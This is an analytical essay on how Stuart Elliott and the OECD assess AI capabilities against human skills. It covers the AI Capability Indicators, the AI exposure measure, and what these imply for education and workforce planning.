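
In 2023 the OECD team considered responding to AI by raising workers' literacy and numeracy to Levels 4 and 5. It recommended strong foundation skills mainly because people need them to learn other things. It also suggested concentrating on tasks AI did poorly, such as evaluating and reflecting on a text. The experts had judged that AI could answer 44% of the literacy questions of that kind, compared with 94% of those that only required finding information.

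The team wrote that better evaluation skills would give people an important advantage over machines. That was doubtful even then, because the average adult had only a 37% chance of success on the same questions. The team's other reason, that people need these skills to judge whether a source is credible, has held up better. People now also need them to judge what an AI system tells them.

Because the experts expected AI to master the whole test by 2026, the team thought schools might have to shift toward teaching students to work with AI. This may be easier than raising literacy. In 1980 most adults would probably have failed PIAAC's basic computer test. By the first PIAAC cycle, fewer than 7% of adults in countries such as Norway and the Netherlands could not use a computer. Students would still need to learn to read well, because a weak reader will have trouble noticing when the AI has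 misread a contract.

The team also advised schools to give people a broad set of skills, because AI is less likely to reproduce many different skills at once. That goal is also demanding, since even in the Netherlands, which did best, only 42% of workers had solid skills in literacy, numeracy and problem solving together.

Elliott's project team returned to the subject in 2025 with the OECD's *What should teachers teach and students learn*, which is about whether AI makes parts of the school curriculum obsolete. The team based the paper on a workshop it held with the National Academies in September 2024, where seven US specialists discussed science education. They were asked to imagine that AI would soon outperform experts at all scientific reasoning but remain poor at physical tasks. This resembles the scenario in Elliott's 2017 talk in which machines automate only cognitive work. Many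 jobs would survive, but people could no longer compete with AI at the scientific reasoning those jobs involve.

The specialists hardly changed the goals of science education. They wanted students to become "competent outsiders", who can understand and evaluate scientific claims without being scientists. Schools would put less weight on preparing a minority for technical careers and more on curiosity and civic life. They would also stop trying to cover every discipline in detail. For example, in a common lesson on sound, students watch sugar jump on plastic wrap near a drum. They could instead start from noise in their neighborhood and ask how sound travels from the highway to their homes and which materials would reduce it.

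These ideas may well be good, but the workshop is weak evidence that AI is a reason to adopt them. The specialists had already supported many of the same goals regardless of AI, and some doubted that AI would ever reach the level in the scenario. A policymaker at the workshop raised the harder question of whether schools still need to teach reading as usual when language models can summarize and explain any text. The OECD's finding that students learn little when they hand tasks to AI is one reason to keep teaching it that way.

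Elliott's position is less definite than the OECD's advice. In 2007 he thought most workers would stay ahead of computers only with unprecedented investments in education. By 2017 he was also describing a future in which work would require less education. In the 2018 essay he concluded that many workers would have to turn to skills other than literacy. He did not say which skills, because researchers did not yet know where most people still outperform computers. Strong foundation skills are worth having in any of these futures, but Elliott has not claimed that they would be enough to keep most people employed.

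## How Elliott wants governments to plan for fast-growing AI capabilities

Elliott wants governments to find out early which skills will still give most people an advantage over computers, because schools cannot react quickly. In 2007 he assumed that schools need at least a decade to make a major change. If a country began one now, it would take effect around 2036, and the first children to spend all twelve years under it would leave school around 2048 and work into the 2090s. Almost everyone over 30 in the 2048 workforce would have left school before the change.

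### Diffusion lag as warning time

Employers are also slow to adopt new technology, and governments can use that delay. In his 2014 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Elliott explained why it occurs. Engineers often have to refine a research technique, or make it cheaper or faster, before anyone can sell it. Companies then have to invest in it, and their staff have to give up a system they know. The research literature can therefore show what computers will be able to do at work several decades ahead, but not when employers will start using them that way.

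Governments may still have too little warning. Elliott wrote in 2018 that they had time to anticipate how the skills needed at work would shift "over the coming decade or two", but that even this might not be enough to develop the new skills. On the dates above, a reform takes about 22 years to produce its first full class of school leavers. The American workforce took a century and a half to move out of farming, but Elliott thought AI and robots might force an equally large shift within several decades.

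He also wrote in 2014 that if retraining failed, the country would have to reconsider how far it relies on paid work to distribute income and give people's lives a focus. A finance ministry would need early warning of that as much as an education ministry would.

### From occasional reviews to a "PISA for AI"

In his 2014 essay, Elliott called for systematic reviews, "once or twice each decade", that would compare everything computers can do with everything workers do. He thought the usual articles about impressive new machines were no substitute, since they cover only a few capabilities at a time.

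In 2018 he also proposed bringing three other kinds of expert into the debate, which computer scientists and economists had dominated. Psychologists would describe what abilities people have, testing experts would show how widely the workforce shares them, and educators would judge how far teaching could raise them. For example, a computer scientist may know that a program negotiates well, but not what share of adults negotiate better or whether the rest could learn to.

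The OECD took up the idea in the AI and the Future of Skills project. In the foreword to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021), Schleicher called the work a first step towards a "PISA for AI". PISA gives education ministers comparable results that they can understand without being testing specialists, and Schleicher wanted something similar for AI. Elliott's team began with expert judgements on tests written for people. According to the OECD's second volume, the team then commissioned methods for selecting direct tests of AI and combining them into indicators.

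The result was the OECD AI Capability Indicators of June 2025. The 30 experts who worked on them included computer scientists, psychologists, labor economists and testing specialists. Twenty-five researchers, some of them from education, reviewed a draft in late 2024. All five kinds of expert on Elliott's list therefore took part, though the educators seem to have been mainly reviewers.

The Indicators are not yet a PISA for AI, because they rely mostly on tests that other people designed. In the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, members of the team described them as groundwork for a future set of tests made for this purpose, which the OECD planned to start developing in 2027.

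### How the Indicators rate AI

The Indicators cover nine areas of human ability, each with a scale of five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as finding information with Google Search. Levels 2 to 4 mark major steps in AI's development. At level 5, AI would reproduce every aspect of the human ability.

The experts rate each area by the highest level at which AI performs reliably. They link benchmarks, the standard tests AI researchers use, to levels on the scale. Vision and language have had such tests for decades, but social interaction and creativity have few. The OECD team explained that the experts therefore also use competitions, studies of individual systems and their own judgement in those two areas.

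Language models were a borderline case. They had most of the features of level 3 in language, but they reasoned poorly, made up facts and could not learn as they went along. The experts gave them a 3 because a system needs only most of a level's features to qualify. These are the OECD's beta ratings for all nine areas:

| Area | Rating | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models have broad knowledge in many languages but reason unreliably |
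| Social interaction | 2 | Language models remember earlier exchanges well but have limited social perception |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules, outperform people in narrow fields such as logistics planning |
| Creativity | 3 | Google's game-playing program AlphaZero found surprising strategies |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models monitor their own understanding but struggle to evaluate what they know |
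| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models apply stored knowledge to new situations but do not learn from experience in the world |
| Vision | 3 | Systems cope with modest changes in lighting and appearance |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms work in highly controlled factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery and factory robots do predefined tasks in structured settings |

The ratings describe AI as it stood in November 2024. They leave out later reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

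Each rating goes to the best system of any type, so the table does not describe any single machine. Language models earned the 3 in language but only a 2 in creativity and a 1 in problem solving. The experts kept the problem-solving rating low because the models were brittle and prone to invent things, even though they thought the models met some of the requirements for level 3, such as solving problems described in ordinary language. A system with all nine ratings would have to combine a language model, a logistics planner, AlphaZero and several robots.

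The same level also means different things in different areas. For example, AI has to stop making up facts to reach level 5 in knowledge, but critical evaluation of knowledge already appears at level 3 in metacognition. The OECD team acknowledged this inconsistency, and also that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. The second inconsistency matters because Elliott's argument depends on how many people outperform the computer. The PIAAC studies estimated this number for literacy and numeracy, but the Indicators do not estimate it for any skill.

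The difference probably explains why the team could write that AI is "still well behind humans across all scales" after its experts had judged that AI could beat the average adult at reading. Level 5 covers everything people can do in an area, and many adults would not reach it either.

### Comparing the ratings with jobs

*The OECD AI exposure measure* uses these ratings to calculate the gap between AI and each occupation's requirements. Elliott's team had sketched the method in 2025. Job experts would judge the levels needed for a sample of occupations and tasks, and statistical and AI methods would extend those judgements to the rest of O*NET. The OECD team illustrated it with one task from a teacher's job, adapting lessons to students' different needs and interests. Here are the levels it gave for that task, with AI's beta ratings subtracted:

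| Ability | Level the task needs | AI's rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 |

AI falls furthest short of what teaching requires in social interaction. Teachers need level 5 there because they have to build rapport and respond to emotional cues while explaining the material.

The three gaps add up to 7, more than the 5.8 that education occupations as a group scored across all nine areas in 2026, presumably because adapting lessons is among the harder things teachers do. The total is only an illustration, because the team called its levels for this task tentative. Adding up gaps also has a weakness, since it treats a step in language as equal to a step in manipulation.

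At the other end of the range, billing clerks, file clerks and data entry keyers have gaps at or near zero, as Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reported. The measure covers about 900 occupations.

Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* pointed out that whether a job with no gap disappears also depends on costs, regulation and how companies organize work. Cheaper work can also attract more customers. Jeffrey Roach, chief economist at the US investment firm LPL Financial, gave the example of diagnostic imaging centers, which were hiring in spring 2026 because lower costs had increased demand, although many people had expected them to cut staff as AI took over more of the analysis. Demand for bookkeepers, however, had fallen.

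Elliott's team wants governments to follow up on the numbers by talking to people in the occupations concerned. These discussions would cover whether society wants AI to do a given task, whether a suitable system exists or is on the way, and what workers would need in order to work alongside it.

The exposure measure is meant for the next 5 to 10 years. That is long enough to plan retraining, or to warn a student who is about to enroll in a bookkeeping course, but it is too short for schools, because Elliott estimates that a major reform begun today would only just be taking effect when the period ended. The measure also starts from current AI, so it cannot show which capabilities will arrive while today's pupils are still in school. The OECD planned a separate effort for 2026, in which expert groups would study research plans and identify likely breakthroughs. That effort may be more useful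 for schools than the exposure measure.

### Ratings that age quickly

AI changes faster than the OECD revises its ratings. The beta ratings were about seven months old when they came out, and the team promised a first update for early 2026. In February 2026, the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, posted on a European Commission website, still described the Indicators as a beta version and listed updating them as a priority for the year. The OECD's project page then featured the exposure measure. The OECD doesn't seem to have released revised ratings since, though it may have changed its online tool without announcing it.

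The delay matters because some of the ratings are now wrong. After AI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, language models no longer belong at the bottom of a problem-solving scale. If AI's cognitive ratings rose by one level, measured exposure would spread from clerical work to computing, mathematics, business and finance, and to parts of management and the life sciences. AI has probably made at least some of that advance already, so a government that relies on the published gaps may underestimate how many occupations are exposed.

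The OECD team answers that human abilities change little, so the scales will stay useful until AI exceeds the full range of human performance. This is a fair defense of the scales, but it does not defend the ratings, which are what governments act on. The scales also depend more on AI than the team implies. The team put what AI could already do at the lower levels and what it could not yet do at the upper ones, which is why every area was rated 2 or 3.

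A better remedy is to ask experts more often, since Elliott's original schedule of one or two reviews a decade now looks far too slow. The OECD planned to launch a monthly survey of AI experts in 2026, modeled on a panel of economists at the University of Chicago.

Even with faster ratings, schools would still lag behind AI. Edgar Prieto Sarrat, who commented on the call for evidence, pointed out that public systems take several years to reform, while AI can change within months. He suggested that the OECD also model how quickly this gap is growing.

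### Whether education should follow forecasts

Thomas Bailey, an economist at Columbia University's Teachers College, questioned at the 2007 workshop whether colleges need forecasts when they can follow what employers ask for and adjust.

Bailey's approach is probably better for short vocational courses, because a college that sees local firms stop hiring billing clerks can close one program and open another within a few years. Forecasts also go wrong, and a government that had believed the 2007 pilot might have trained too few teachers.

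But employers advertise for the skills they need now, and a child who starts school this year will not apply for a job until the late 2030s. Reading and reasoning take most of a childhood to develop, so schools cannot wait until employers advertise for these skills to start teaching them. Bailey's approach also assumes that students can learn whatever employers want next, which Elliott doubts.

Other critics think that projects like Elliott's give skills for work too much influence over education. Ben Williamson, who studies education technology at the University of Edinburgh, made this criticism of the OECD project in 2021. Downes (2021), in *PISA for machine learners*, quoted his concern that its emphasis on skills could displace "other accounts of the purposes and priorities of education". (Stephen Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning, was more worried that the OECD would underestimate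 AI.)

The OECD team has partly answered Williamson. It wrote in 2025 that the Indicators cannot settle questions of value, such as whether society wants machines to teach. The specialists at its workshop on science education also gave more weight to curiosity and civic life. But the project measures AI against human abilities used at work, so it offers little help to a ministry that wants to protect art or citizenship for their own sake.

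In September 2026, Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, published a broader criticism of AI frameworks, *Are AI Frameworks complicit in turning schools into AI testing grounds*. The article is by two academics, Susan Robertson and Michele Martini, and is not a statement by the federation. They ask whether such frameworks protect pupils and teachers or mainly encourage more use of AI, which supplies technology companies with data.

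*Turning Schools into AI Testing Grounds and Sites of Extraction*, by Robertson and Martini, examined how the OECD and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, define "AI literacy", meaning what students should know about AI. Its evidence concerns advice on what to teach, not the Indicators, which rate machines. But the paper's point that international organizations have considerable power over national education policy still applies to the Indicators. The OECD's framework for AI literacy, written with the European Commission, will inform part of the PISA test in 2029. If the Indicators gain similar influence, mistakes in the ratings could affect schools in many countries at once.

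### How much warning is left

Elliott's plan depends on the diffusion lag, and generative AI is a good test of that lag. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a nationally representative US survey and finds adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers in many occupations use generative AI for many kinds of tasks, but in most of those occupations fewer than half of workers use it.

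That is much faster than the decades Elliott described for electronic invoicing, since ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. The early part of the lag has shrunk the most. In 2014 Elliott could read about a system in a journal years before any company sold one, and in 2016 the PIAAC experts allowed for the time and money needed to adapt a technique to one test. People can now try a general-purpose model on a new task the day a company releases it. Governments therefore get less notice from research journals than they used to.

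Employers have been slower to replace people. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI* reports no widespread displacement, based on 2026 surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries. Few firms said AI had played a major role in cutting staff, and most did not expect it to soon. This part of the lag still gives governments some time, though nobody knows how much.

Governments will also have to track how workplaces adopt AI, because measures of capability predict poorly who will use it. Bick and colleagues found that exposure scores explain some of the differences in adoption between occupations and tasks, but far from all. Workers who do very similar jobs also differ widely in whether they use AI.

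People who have just left education may get the least warning. In the OECD's surveys, AI appeared to pose a larger risk to early-career and low-skilled workers than to others. If companies adjust by hiring fewer beginners, school leavers could struggle well before total employment in an occupation falls.
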